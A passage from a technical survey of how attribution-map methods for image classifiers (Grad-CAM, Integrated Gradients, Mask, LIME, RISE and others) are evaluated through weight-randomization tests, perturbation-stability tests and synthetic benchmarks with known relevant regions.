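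Their results on counterfactual explanations, which are altered inputs that receive a different label, are relevant to Mask. The nearest counterfactual is informative even for complicated functions, because it tells the user that no closer input changes the label. An arbitrary counterfactual is uninformative for continuous functions in general. Mask looks for the smallest effective deletion, but gradient descent may stop at a larger one. By analogy, a Mask result supports conclusions about other deletions only to the extent that the search has found the smallest one.

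## Tests that scramble the network or disturb the image

The theory of gradients covers so few of these methods that researchers also compare the methods by experiment. In one group of experiments, they destroy the network's learned weights. The attribution map should then change, because an explanation of the network has to depend on those weights. In the other group, they alter the image imperceptibly without changing the prediction, and the map should stay nearly the same.

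A useless map can meet both requirements. Suppose a program seeds a random number generator with the network's weights and displays the numbers as a heatmap. New weights produce a completely different heatmap, while changes to the image have no effect. Sarpong and Commey call the first kind of test necessary but not sufficient, since a map that passes it depends on the model but can still be wrong.

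### Randomizing weights and labels

Adebayo and colleagues designed two tests of the first requirement. One replaces learned weights with random numbers, starting at the layer that produces the logits and working back toward the input until no learned weights remain. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 stages. A variant randomizes a single layer and leaves the rest intact. After each stage, the researchers made a new map for the same image and compared it with the original.

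The other test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it reproduces more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network can only memorize the labels, so its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. If an explanation method produces similar maps for this network and for one trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot show what the properly trained network learned about the classes.

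Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of the similarity between two maps. Two are rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels by value, one with the signs of the values and one without. The third, structural similarity (SSIM), compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches, and the fourth compares the directions of edges.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed both when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network and when they shuffled the labels. SmoothGrad maps changed substantially with shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network was randomized. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly with shuffled labels, but they still gave positive importance to most of a handwritten digit.

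Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, and the rank correlation without signs stayed high. With signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the image, and a small example shows the effect. Take four pixels with values (0, 0, 1, 1) and multiply them by two unrelated sets of numbers:

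(0, 0, 1, 1) ⊙ (3, −2, 5, −4) = (0, 0, 5, −4)
(0, 0, 1, 1) ⊙ (−1, 4, −3, 2) = (0, 0, −3, 2)

Both results rank the pixels in the same order if signs are ignored, but in opposite orders if signs are kept. Over many random draws, the signed correlation averages zero. The unsigned agreement comes entirely from the image and is strongest for pictures such as handwritten digits, where most pixels are zero.

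Even the plain gradient can outline objects without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3 × 3 filter w, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. Its gradient at pixel (i, j) is

∂S/∂x_ij = Σ_kl a_{i+k, j+l} w_kl

where k and l run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform part of the image, the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern of active units differs, so the edge shows up in the map, whatever the filter.

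Adebayo and colleagues cited Mask and LIME but didn't test them or any other method that removes parts of the image. They also didn't test feature visualization, which would require comparing the images synthesized from the trained network with those from the random one. Mask's definition suggests that if a fully random network gives a class nearly the same probability for every image, the penalty should leave the mask almost empty, because deleting pixels would barely change that probability. The result is harder to predict when only the top layers are random, partly because every search starts from a circle at the centre of the image.

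### Newer results for more methods

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeated the weight test with a wider range of methods on 565 ImageNet photographs. It randomized every convolutional layer and nearly every linear one, but kept the trained normalization layers and parts of the transformer's attention. Each cell below gives the rank correlation without signs, followed by the correlation of edge directions. Values near zero mean the randomized network's map had little in common with the original network's map.

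| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 / 0.10 | 0.23 / 0.21 | 0.01 / 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 / 0.35 | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.07 | Not tested |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.18 / 0.13 | −0.50 / 0.15 | Not tested |
| LIME | 0.26 / 0.86 | Constant map | 0.25 / 0.86 |
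| KernelSHAP | 0.08 / 0.87 | Constant map | 0.13 / 0.87 |

The gradient and Grad-CAM again did well, and Integrated Gradients again kept some of the image's structure. The results for LIME and KernelSHAP show why one measure is not enough. The edges in their maps hardly moved because they follow the borders of the superpixels, which come from the photograph and are the same for any network. On the random ResNet-50, hiding superpixels no longer affected the output, so the maps were blank.

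RISE doesn't use superpixels, but its maps can also look unchanged by one measure and completely changed by another. In 28 cases from *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a vision transformer, RISE maps from before and after full randomization had a cosine similarity of 0.999. But their rank correlation was −0.08, and the top tenth of the pixels overlapped by 9.6%, about what chance would give. RISE gives even an irrelevant pixel the average prediction, so all its values can lie close together. For example, the maps (1.00, 1.01, 1.02) and (1.02, 1.01, 1.00) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999 even though they rank the three pixels in opposite orders. The ranking is the informative part of a RISE map, and by that measure RISE passed this test.

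### Objections to the randomization test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the pictures used in these tests. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map should highlight it, and the map of an untrained network may well highlight it too. The two maps then look alike even if the method works. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same problem.

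They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the image from an untrained one. In one task, each picture put two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy on this task. Both its gradient maps and its guided backpropagation maps highlighted the espresso, while maps from a random network highlighted both halves, so guided backpropagation passes this test.

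The evidence consists only of example maps, but they show that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. On ordinary photographs, however, its maps of a trained and an untrained network can be nearly indistinguishable, so this evidence doesn't make the method safe to use on them. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that if both methods pass once the task is chosen carefully, the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

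Test results also depend on the network, so a verdict on a method from one architecture may not hold for another. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, with and without SmoothGrad's averaging, to three object detectors. Maps for EfficientDet-D0 passed both the weight and label tests. Maps for SSD, an older detector, hardly changed when the weights were randomized, and those for Faster R-CNN had checkerboard patterns that persisted as the weights changed.

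Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the similarity measure. For two patches A and B with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, structural similarity is

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Unrelated noise has zero covariance, which makes the second factor tiny. For two heatmaps of uniform noise between 0 and 1, with the common choice C₂ = 0.0009, that factor is about 0.005. Noise therefore gets a nearly perfect score. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, so their good scores may partly reflect their speckle. Grad-CAM's smooth maps have the opposite disadvantage. In Adebayo and colleagues' own results for Inception v3, structural similarity placed Grad-CAM among the methods that changed least, next to guided backpropagation, even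 though they judged that it passed.

Binder and colleagues also criticize randomizing from the top layer down, because this leaves the lower layers working. If those layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no random layer above them can, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a unit receives activations of 10 and 1, with random weights drawn from the same normal distribution. When the larger activation contributes positively, the smaller one's contribution matches or exceeds it only about 3% of the time. In a ResNet, the skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. After one layer of a ResNet-34 was randomized, its logits still correlated strongly with the original ones, so a map that changed completely would have misrepresented the network.

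Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient methods in the randomization test, but clearly better in a test that blurred the highest-ranked patches and measured the fall in the class score. This does not settle which ranking of the methods to believe, because blurring an object's most textured parts could hurt any classifier, and guided backpropagation tends to highlight texture. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomization only as a yes-or-no test of whether a map responds to the weights, not to rank the methods that pass.

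### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the randomization test in two ways. One, the smooth version, averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, and randomizes the network from the bottom up. Gradient methods did worse on it because averaging removed some of the speckle that had helped them, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in structural similarity between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

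The efficient version drops the comparison between two maps. It sorts each map's values into bins and computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, which is high when the values spread evenly over the bins. The score is the relative rise after full randomization:

q = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

This test ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original order. But a histogram doesn't record where values appear in the map, so if randomization moved a Grad-CAM highlight from a dog to the sky without changing its values, q would be zero despite the change.

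Hedström and colleagues checked how the tests themselves responded to small and large disturbances, and found that both versions were usually more reliable than the original. None scored above 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the efficient test, random heatmaps sometimes ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP, though by small margins. Every method responded at least somewhat to randomization, so all passed the yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues recommend. The original failure of guided backpropagation is therefore better described as very weak dependence on the weights than as no dependence.

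A map can also stay similar when the calculation behind it changes. *Playing the Network Backward* traced the paths LRP uses to pass the score back through a network. Randomization changed the paths almost entirely, but on the vision transformer the maps from before and after still had a rank correlation of 0.45. This similarity is still a failure for someone using the map to debug a network, because they see only the map.

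### Small changes to the image

The second requirement is stability. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, showed that two images can look the same to people and receive the same label, yet have very different maps. They tested gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Small random changes to the images altered the maps, and deliberately chosen changes altered them drastically.

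Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, trace this to the curvature of the network's function. For a small change δ to the image, with g the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives,

score changes by about g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ
gradient changes by about Hδ

If the perturbation δ is at right angles to the gradient g, the first term is zero and the score hardly changes, but a large Hessian H can still change the gradient's direction. For example, let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 50x₂². At (1, 0) the score is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (1, 0.02) the score is 1.02 and the gradient is (1, 2), so the second pixel changes from irrelevant to most important in a gradient explanation.

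One remedy is to reduce the curvature by replacing each ReLU with softplus, ln(1 + e^{βx})/β. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, while softplus's slope changes gradually, at a rate of at most β/4. As with SmoothGrad, the resulting map is steadier but describes a smoother function than the original network.

Curvature explains less about the other families. In a ResNet with global average pooling, Grad-CAM's weights at the last convolutional layer are constants, so only changes in the feature maps can move the highlight. Mask can become unstable when two different masks achieve nearly the same objective. In the earlier example with f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), keeping either pixel was equally good, so a tiny change to the image could switch the result from one to the other. LIME's maps can vary even when the image stays the same. *SAM* (2020) found that they often change with the random seed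 that selects which superpixels to hide.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, measured the stability of explanations under everyday changes to a photograph, such as rotating it by 15 degrees, shifting it by 20 pixels, brightening or compressing it. They compared Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP (a related method), Grad-CAM and LIME on about 70,000 images and four networks, and counted only cases where the predicted class stayed the same. Other stability measures, including the widely used max-sensitivity, do not require this, so a map can get a worse score for correctly following a new prediction.

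Grad-CAM was the most stable method on all three datasets, and rotation and shifting disturbed the maps more than changes in brightness did. The scoring partly explains this, because it compares maps position by position without realigning them. If a dog shifts by 20 pixels, a map that correctly shifts with it scores lower. A broad Grad-CAM blob still overlaps its old position, but a finely speckled map may not overlap at all. Speckle therefore lowers a gradient map's score here, although it improves the score in the randomization test. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar stress that a perfectly stable method can consistently highlight irrelevant features.

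### A changed prediction with an unchanged map

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, studied the reverse failure, in which the prediction changes but the map does not. They tested four interpreters: the gradient, CAM, Dabkowski and Gal's learned masker, and Mask. For 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, they looked for imperceptible changes that would make the classifier choose a wrong class while the map still resembled the original.

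With the gradient, CAM and the learned masker, the attacks changed the prediction in every case, on both ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. With Mask, they succeeded in 98% of cases on ResNet-50 and 96% on DenseNet-169. The classifiers gave the wrong classes an average probability of at least 0.98. For all four interpreters, the region highlighted in the attacked image overlapped the one highlighted in the original by more than 0.5 on average, where 1 is identical. The overlap was 0.65 for Mask and 0.93 for the learned masker, compared with 0.21 and 0.29 for ordinary adversarial images. On a skin-lesion classifier, the overlap exceeded 0.62 for all four interpreters.

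Mask needed a separate attack. The other three methods compute their maps in a fixed sequence of steps, so the gradient of the map with respect to the image is available, at least approximately. Mask produces its map by running an optimization, which would have to run again after every change to the image. Zhang and colleagues could only approximate how the map would respond, so their slightly lower success rate against Mask may reflect a less accurate attack rather than a more robust explanation. When they distorted the images' geometry instead of changing pixel values, Mask did seem more resilient than the others.

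These results limit what a user can conclude from a sensible-looking map. Fong and Vedaldi could detect adversarial images from Mask's heatmaps, but those images had not been designed to preserve the heatmap. An attacker who knows which interpreter is in use can make adversarial images much harder to detect this way. As a partial defence, Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing maps from different types of interpreter, which may expose the attack because a change that works against one type often fails against another.

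### Networks altered to mislead

An attacker who controls the network can change its explanations without altering the images. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned VGG-19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 so that their explanations changed radically while their accuracy stayed almost the same. The changes affected gradient maps, LRP and Grad-CAM, and generalized to the whole validation set. Altering a network to deceive one method could also deceive others.

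Explaining probabilities instead of logits defeats Lerma and Lucas's trick, but it does not protect in general against fine-tuning, which changes the network itself. Geirhos and colleagues showed that feature visualizations can be manipulated in similar ways. The 2019 experiments did not test Mask. Mask depends on the network's outputs for partly blurred images, and these can change while the network stays accurate on ordinary photographs, so accuracy alone does not show that Mask's explanations are reliable either.

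## Tests in which part of the image is known to be unused

A map can depend on the network's weights, stay steady when the image changes slightly, and still highlight the wrong place. To detect that error, a tester has to know something about which parts of the image affect the class score. One solution is to make sure that some region cannot affect the score, so that any importance a map gives it is an error of the method.

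Some researchers cut the connections between a region and the score, which guarantees that the region has no effect. Others build images in which a region carries no information about the right answer, then train a network to classify them accurately. This doesn't guarantee that the region is unused, because an uninformative background can still shift a logit slightly.

Getting the same prediction after covering a region is weaker evidence that the network doesn't use it. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) examines networks that use heart ultrasound to estimate what fraction of its blood a ventricle pumps out with each beat. The study replaced the ventricle with structureless texture of similar brightness. According to the paper, an unchanged prediction does not prove that the network ignores the ventricle, because the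 surrounding muscle may carry the same information.

### Four photographs in a grid

Rao and colleagues started from an existing test, the grid pointing game (GridPG). It arranges four ImageNet photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid, runs the network on the whole grid and explains one class at a time. The localization score for photograph i is the share of the positive attribution that falls on it:

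L_i = Σ_{p in photograph i} A⁺(p) / Σ_{all p} A⁺(p)

Here A⁺(p) is the attribution of pixel p, with negative values set to zero. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. The test uses only photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence when each is shown alone, so each should contain strong evidence for its own class and little for other classes.

In GridPG, however, no region is certain to be unused. If a grid contains two breeds of dog, the fur in one photograph can raise the logit of the other breed, and a faithful map should show this. When attribution falls on the wrong photograph, the tester can't tell whether the method made a mistake or the network used that photograph.

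Rao and colleagues therefore designed DiFull, in which each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, so the other three cannot influence its score. In a variant called DiPart, the convolutional layers process the whole grid and only the heads are separate. Pixels just across a border can still have some effect, because some receptive fields extend across it. The two settings gave similar results.

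In both DiFull and DiPart, the top left and bottom right photographs show the same class. A method that highlights the features of a class wherever they occur will mark both photographs, even though only one affects the score being explained.

Rao and colleagues tested VGG11 and ResNet18 with 2,000 maps per method and setting. They explained all four photographs in each of 500 grids for GridPG, and the two matching corners in each of 1,000 grids for DiFull and DiPart. The methods included four that backpropagate to the pixels, five related to CAM, occlusion and RISE.

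The DiFull evaluation did not include Mask, but Mask's definition suggests it should do well there. Deleting a pixel that is disconnected from the class score cannot lower that score and adds to the penalty, so the best mask leaves the pixel unchanged, except where its smoothness makes it spill over a border. Feature visualization cannot be tested this way because it does not produce a map of the grid.

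### The same layer for every method

Rao and colleagues applied every method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer to separate the effect of each method from that of the layer where it is usually applied.

On GridPG, the gradient methods did poorly at the input, where positive attribution was almost as likely to fall outside the target photograph as inside it. But at the last layer, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients localized about as well as Grad-CAM. When Grad-CAM and most of its relatives were applied at the input, their maps outlined edges in all four photographs, and their median scores fell below the 0.25 of a uniform map. Much of the usual contrast between tidy Grad-CAM maps and speckled gradient maps therefore comes from the choice of layer.

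The plain gradient did not benefit in the same way. In ResNet18, the last convolutional layer feeds into global average pooling, so every cell of a feature map has the same gradient. The resulting saliency map is uniform and can't show which parts of the image matter. Gradient times input works at this layer because the activations show where the features are.

In the longer version of the study, Rao and colleagues found the same trends in seven convolutional networks, including VGG19 and ResNet152. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients improved steadily from the input to the last layer, while Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM performed poorly until close to the last layer.

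The methods ranked differently on DiFull. The gradient methods were almost perfect at every layer, but this was nearly guaranteed because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. Occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the score. It lost some accuracy at later layers, where the occluding square is large compared with the feature map and overlaps the neighbouring photographs.

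Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, the same fault as in the earlier 2 × 2 example. LayerCAM, which works cell by cell, did not have this fault.

This failure matters less for an ordinary ResNet18, which lacks DiFull's separate heads. In that network, a second dog would add to the score for "dog", so Grad-CAM would be right to highlight it. The failure is more relevant to networks such as VGG, whose fully connected layers apply different weights to different positions.

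RISE did poorly in every setting and at every layer. Rao and colleagues attribute this to its random masks, because an irrelevant pixel gets credit whenever it is visible together with relevant ones. The localization score may make RISE look worse than it is, because irrelevant pixels also get positive values in a RISE map. If every pixel in the target photograph gets 1 and every pixel in the other three gets 0.75, the score is 1/(1 + 3 × 0.75) ≈ 0.31, even though every target pixel ranks above every other pixel.

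The longer study also tested LRP, which scored best overall on GridPG, though its results depended on the propagation rules. Versions that strongly favoured positive contributions localized well at every layer, while those that treated positive and negative contributions almost equally did poorly at the input. Rao and colleagues explain that favouring positive contributions preserves the signs found at the last layer, where localization is easy, but leaves out negative evidence from earlier layers. They also show that rewriting a network without changing its output can make LRP highlight pixels that have no influence on the logit.

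### Why blurring improves some pixel maps

Rao and colleagues then blurred the finished pixel maps. On VGG11, Integrated Gradients at the input, blurred with a kernel 257 pixels wide, localized better on GridPG than Grad-CAM did at the last layer, even though Integrated Gradients at the input explains the whole network.

The table also gives the rank correlation between Grad-CAM's localization scores at the last layer and those of the blurred pixel maps, as a check on whether the two methods succeed on the same images.

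| Kernel width in pixels | Integrated Gradients, VGG11 | Integrated Gradients, ResNet18 | Gradient times input, VGG11 | Gradient times input, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 17 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 65 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 129 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 257 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

A correlation of 0.80 means that the two methods tend to do well and badly on the same images, but their maps may still differ pixel by pixel.

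Blurring helps because positive and negative values cancel. Suppose the target photograph has two pixels with attributions of 10 and −8, and another photograph has two with 9 and −10. If we count only positive values, the target's share is 10/19, or about 0.53. If we first sum the values within each photograph, the totals are 2 and −1, and the target's share becomes 1. In a network made of linear layers and ReLUs, gradient times input summed over the whole image equals the logit, apart from the effect of the biases. The sum over a region therefore approximates that region's contribution, provided the network combines information mainly over short distances.

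Batch normalization, which shifts and rescales activations partly by subtracting their mean, interferes with this for gradient times input. For example, an activation of 3 with a weight of 2 contributes 6. If the network first subtracts a mean of 4, the activation becomes −1 and contributes −2, and the bias has to supply the other 8 to keep the output the same. The contribution has changed sign, and most of the evidence has moved into a bias that the map leaves out. To test this explanation, Rao and colleagues added batch normalization to VGG11, and blurring gradient times input then brought no systematic improvement. Integrated Gradients is probably less affected because it satisfies completeness whatever the biases are.

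Blurring with a 129-pixel kernel makes an attribution map about as coarse as a Grad-CAM map, because the kernel's standard deviation is about 32 pixels, the width of one cell in ResNet18's last feature map. Blurring also spreads attribution across the borders between photographs, which slightly lowers the DiFull score. On GridPG, blurring still gave better localization than SmoothGrad's averaging over 15 noisy copies of the image, except for gradient times input on ResNet18.

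### A network cut off from the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a single image instead of a grid and prevented the network from using its lowest part. They began with a theorem about a small network that has one convolutional layer with V filters, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. All the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the feature maps are zero. The filters and the remaining weights are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, as they might be before training. If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value in cell (i, j) satisfies

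E[GC_ij] ≥ ((V − 20)/√V) · √(h′w′/(16π)) · (τ²/(hw)) · ‖m‖₂

where h × w is the size of the feature maps, h′ × w′ is their size after pooling, and m is the patch of the image under the filter at that cell. The bound is the same for cells in the used and unused halves, and it is positive unless the patch is completely black.

Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, so the connections to the upper half also determine how brightly the channel appears in the lower half. With random connections, the weighted sum in a cell is as likely to be negative as positive. The final ReLU sets negative sums to zero and keeps positive ones, so the average is positive. The theorem therefore establishes that Grad-CAM does not exclude the unused half, but not how bright that half will be after training.

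Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a version of VGG16 on ImageNet with some connections permanently set to zero. The network's last feature maps measure 14 × 14, and the zeroed connections are those from the lowest nine rows to the first fully connected layer. The receptive fields of the other five rows extend partway down the image, so only the lowest 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, have no influence on the output. The network classified 66.5% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network with those connections intact, so it is still a realistic classifier.

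They then made two sets of 100 test images with an animal in the unused strip and another of the same species above it. One set joins parts of two ImageNet photographs, and the other comes from an image generator. They scored each map by

μ = 100 × ‖values in the unused strip‖₂ / ‖all values‖₂

The score uses a norm that squares the values before adding them, so it differs from the percentage of attribution in the strip. A uniform map would score 100 × √(54/224) ≈ 49.

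| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Opti-CAM optimizes the channel weights to keep the class score high when the image is multiplied by the map. Eigen-CAM did no better than a uniform map, unsurprisingly, since it uses neither the class nor the classification head. Grad-CAM's average score was less than half that of a uniform map, but its standard deviation on the joined photographs was 13.4, so some maps were much worse than average. The test images deliberately place a suitable animal in the strip, and ordinary photographs with less activity there might produce smaller errors.

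HiResCAM gets a perfect score on this test but makes the opposite error, leaving blank some pixels that the classifier uses. The gradient is zero in the nine disconnected rows of the feature maps, so the enlarged map is blank over the lowest 61% of the image, although only 24% is unused. Pixels between these two boundaries affect the class score through the receptive fields of the rows above. HiResCAM's map is correct for the cells of the feature maps, but, like the other CAM methods, it treats each cell as representing only the pixels directly beneath it. A gradient taken back to the pixels would be zero throughout the unused strip and could still be non-zero everywhere above it. A test score computed only on the strip cannot detect HiResCAM's error, and would be perfect even for a map that was blank everywhere.

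### Questions about synthetic scenes

The tests so far involved altering the network. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) instead leaves the network intact and controls the images. Each scene shows three to ten objects (cubes, spheres and cylinders) on a plain grey surface. The network receives a scene and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and chooses one of 28 answers. The question determines which object matters, so a good explanation method has to produce different maps for questions about different objects in the same image.

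The main test used 39,761 questions, each about a single object. The network, which compares all pairs of cells in its last feature maps, answered 98.2% of them correctly, and Arras and colleagues explained only the correct answers. They measured mass accuracy, which is the share of the attribution that falls on the target object. They also measured rank accuracy, which is the share of the K highest-ranked pixels that fall on the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object.

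| Method | Mass on the target | Rank accuracy on the target | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The last column shows the share of attribution on the background, which should be irrelevant. It was 3% for Integrated Gradients and 68% for Grad-CAM. The methods ranked in largely the same order on 100,000 more complicated questions.

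These figures show each method at its best, because Arras and colleagues chose the variant of each that scored highest on the benchmark. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour of the training images as its baseline, but only 0.27 with the usual black baseline. A user without a correct map to compare against could not have chosen between variants this way.

The mass scores also put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage. Pixel methods give three values per pixel, one for each colour, and the best ways of combining them involved squaring. Squaring concentrates a map on its highest values. If one target pixel has a value of 3 and nine background pixels have a value of 1, squaring raises the target's share of the total from 25% (3/12) to 50% (9/18). Grad-CAM's maps already have one value per position, so they were not squared.

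Rank accuracy avoids the problem because squaring positive values does not change their order. Grad-CAM still came last on this measure, partly because of its low resolution. For objects covering more than 1,000 pixels, its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55, the same as the plain gradient's. Arras and colleagues also attribute the low score to the averaging of gradients, which mixes information from the whole image.

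This ranking almost reverses that of the randomization tests, in which Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomizing a network moves the test too far from the prediction being explained. In their data, roughly four fifths of the attribution that guided backpropagation placed on objects was on the target. An edge detector would have outlined every object, so the maps must have depended on the question. Like the results for the espresso and baboon pictures, however, this result does not show that the method is safe to use on ordinary photographs.

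The benchmark assumes that the network bases its answer on the target object. Shadows are a possible exception, because they lie outside the object but can reveal its shape. Arras and colleagues tested the assumption with questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself. The scores of the best three methods rose by no more than 0.02, which suggests that the network relied mainly on the object for the other questions too.

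*Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) extends these tests beyond classification, using small images in which the left half determines the direction a network must predict and the right half is irrelevant. Its results show that a map can fail because of the output it explains. Some maps explain the sum of the network's output numbers, but for some images this sum barely changes when the predicted direction does. In the 52 of 2,000 images where this problem was worst, the score for placing attribution on the correct half averaged 0.495, while the score for a method that accounts for the output's geometry stayed close to 1.

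### Inside the region that is used

These tests can detect attribution to pixels that couldn't have affected the output, but they can't rank maps that avoid the unused region. If the target photograph in a DiFull grid shows a gazelle, a map that highlights only its head and a map that highlights only the sky in one corner of the photograph both score 1. Rao and colleagues therefore call good localization on DiFull a necessary but not sufficient condition for a good method.

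Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, also compare the importance of parts within the object. They created 50 species of cartoon bird, each with a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail, and trained networks to tell them apart. The background contains random objects that carry no information about the species. Because the images are computer renderings, the researchers can remove a wing and render the scene again. Half of the training images also had random parts missing, so the network is familiar with incomplete birds. This avoids the main objection to blurring or blacking out part of a photograph, which is that the altered image is unlike the training images.

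One of their scores measures how well a map leaves out irrelevant items. They remove each bird part and background object in turn and call it unimportant if the logit falls by less than 5%. The score is 1 minus the share of these items that the map marks as important. Another score is the rank correlation between the attribution on each bird part and the fall in the logit when that part is removed, rescaled so that 1 means the same order and 0.5 means no relationship. Each cell in the table gives the results for VGG16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

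| Method | Leaving out unimportant items | Ordering the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.97 / 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.67 / 0.59 / 0.65 |
| Gradient times input | 0.94 / 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.55 / 0.54 / 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 / 0.74 / 0.91 | 0.75 / 0.55 / 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.84 / 0.63 / 0.83 | 0.73 / 0.56 / 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.92 / 0.78 / 0.85 | Not measured |

A method that avoids irrelevant items does not necessarily rank the relevant ones correctly. On VGG16, Integrated Gradients was best at leaving out irrelevant items, but Grad-CAM and RISE ranked the parts better. The differences between networks were as large as those between methods. On ResNet-50, every method's ranking was only slightly related to the correct one. Hesse and colleagues identify the ranking of parts as a weakness of all the methods they examined.

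RISE did much better here than on the grids, but the scoring may have helped it. A part's importance is the sum of the attribution over its pixels, so a map with a high value everywhere ranks the parts by size. If large parts such as wings tend to matter more to the network, such a map can score well without locating any evidence.

Like occlusion, the reference values can understate the importance of a part when other parts supply the same evidence. If the other parts are enough to identify the species, the beak will have a low reference value even if the network uses it. Hesse and colleagues accept this simplification because an attribution map also gives each part a separate importance.

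Researchers can also use images whose correct attribution map is known to test which scores are reliable when it is unknown. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, using the same range of backgrounds for every class. Their networks reached about 99% accuracy, so the correct map is presumably the shape. They made maps with ten attribution methods and checked how well several common scores agreed with the maps' similarity to the correct map.

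Average Drop multiplies the image by the map and measures how far the class probability falls. It agreed least with the correct answer, both on these images and on FunnyBirds, and it gave a high score to a useless map with a value of 0.5 at every pixel except two. ROAD, which removes pixels in order of importance and blends the gaps into their surroundings, was more reliable and gave that map a low score. The ImageNet comparison in which Score-CAM beat RISE, Grad-CAM and Mask used a score similar to Average Drop.

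## Tests on ordinary photographs: deletion, retraining and localization

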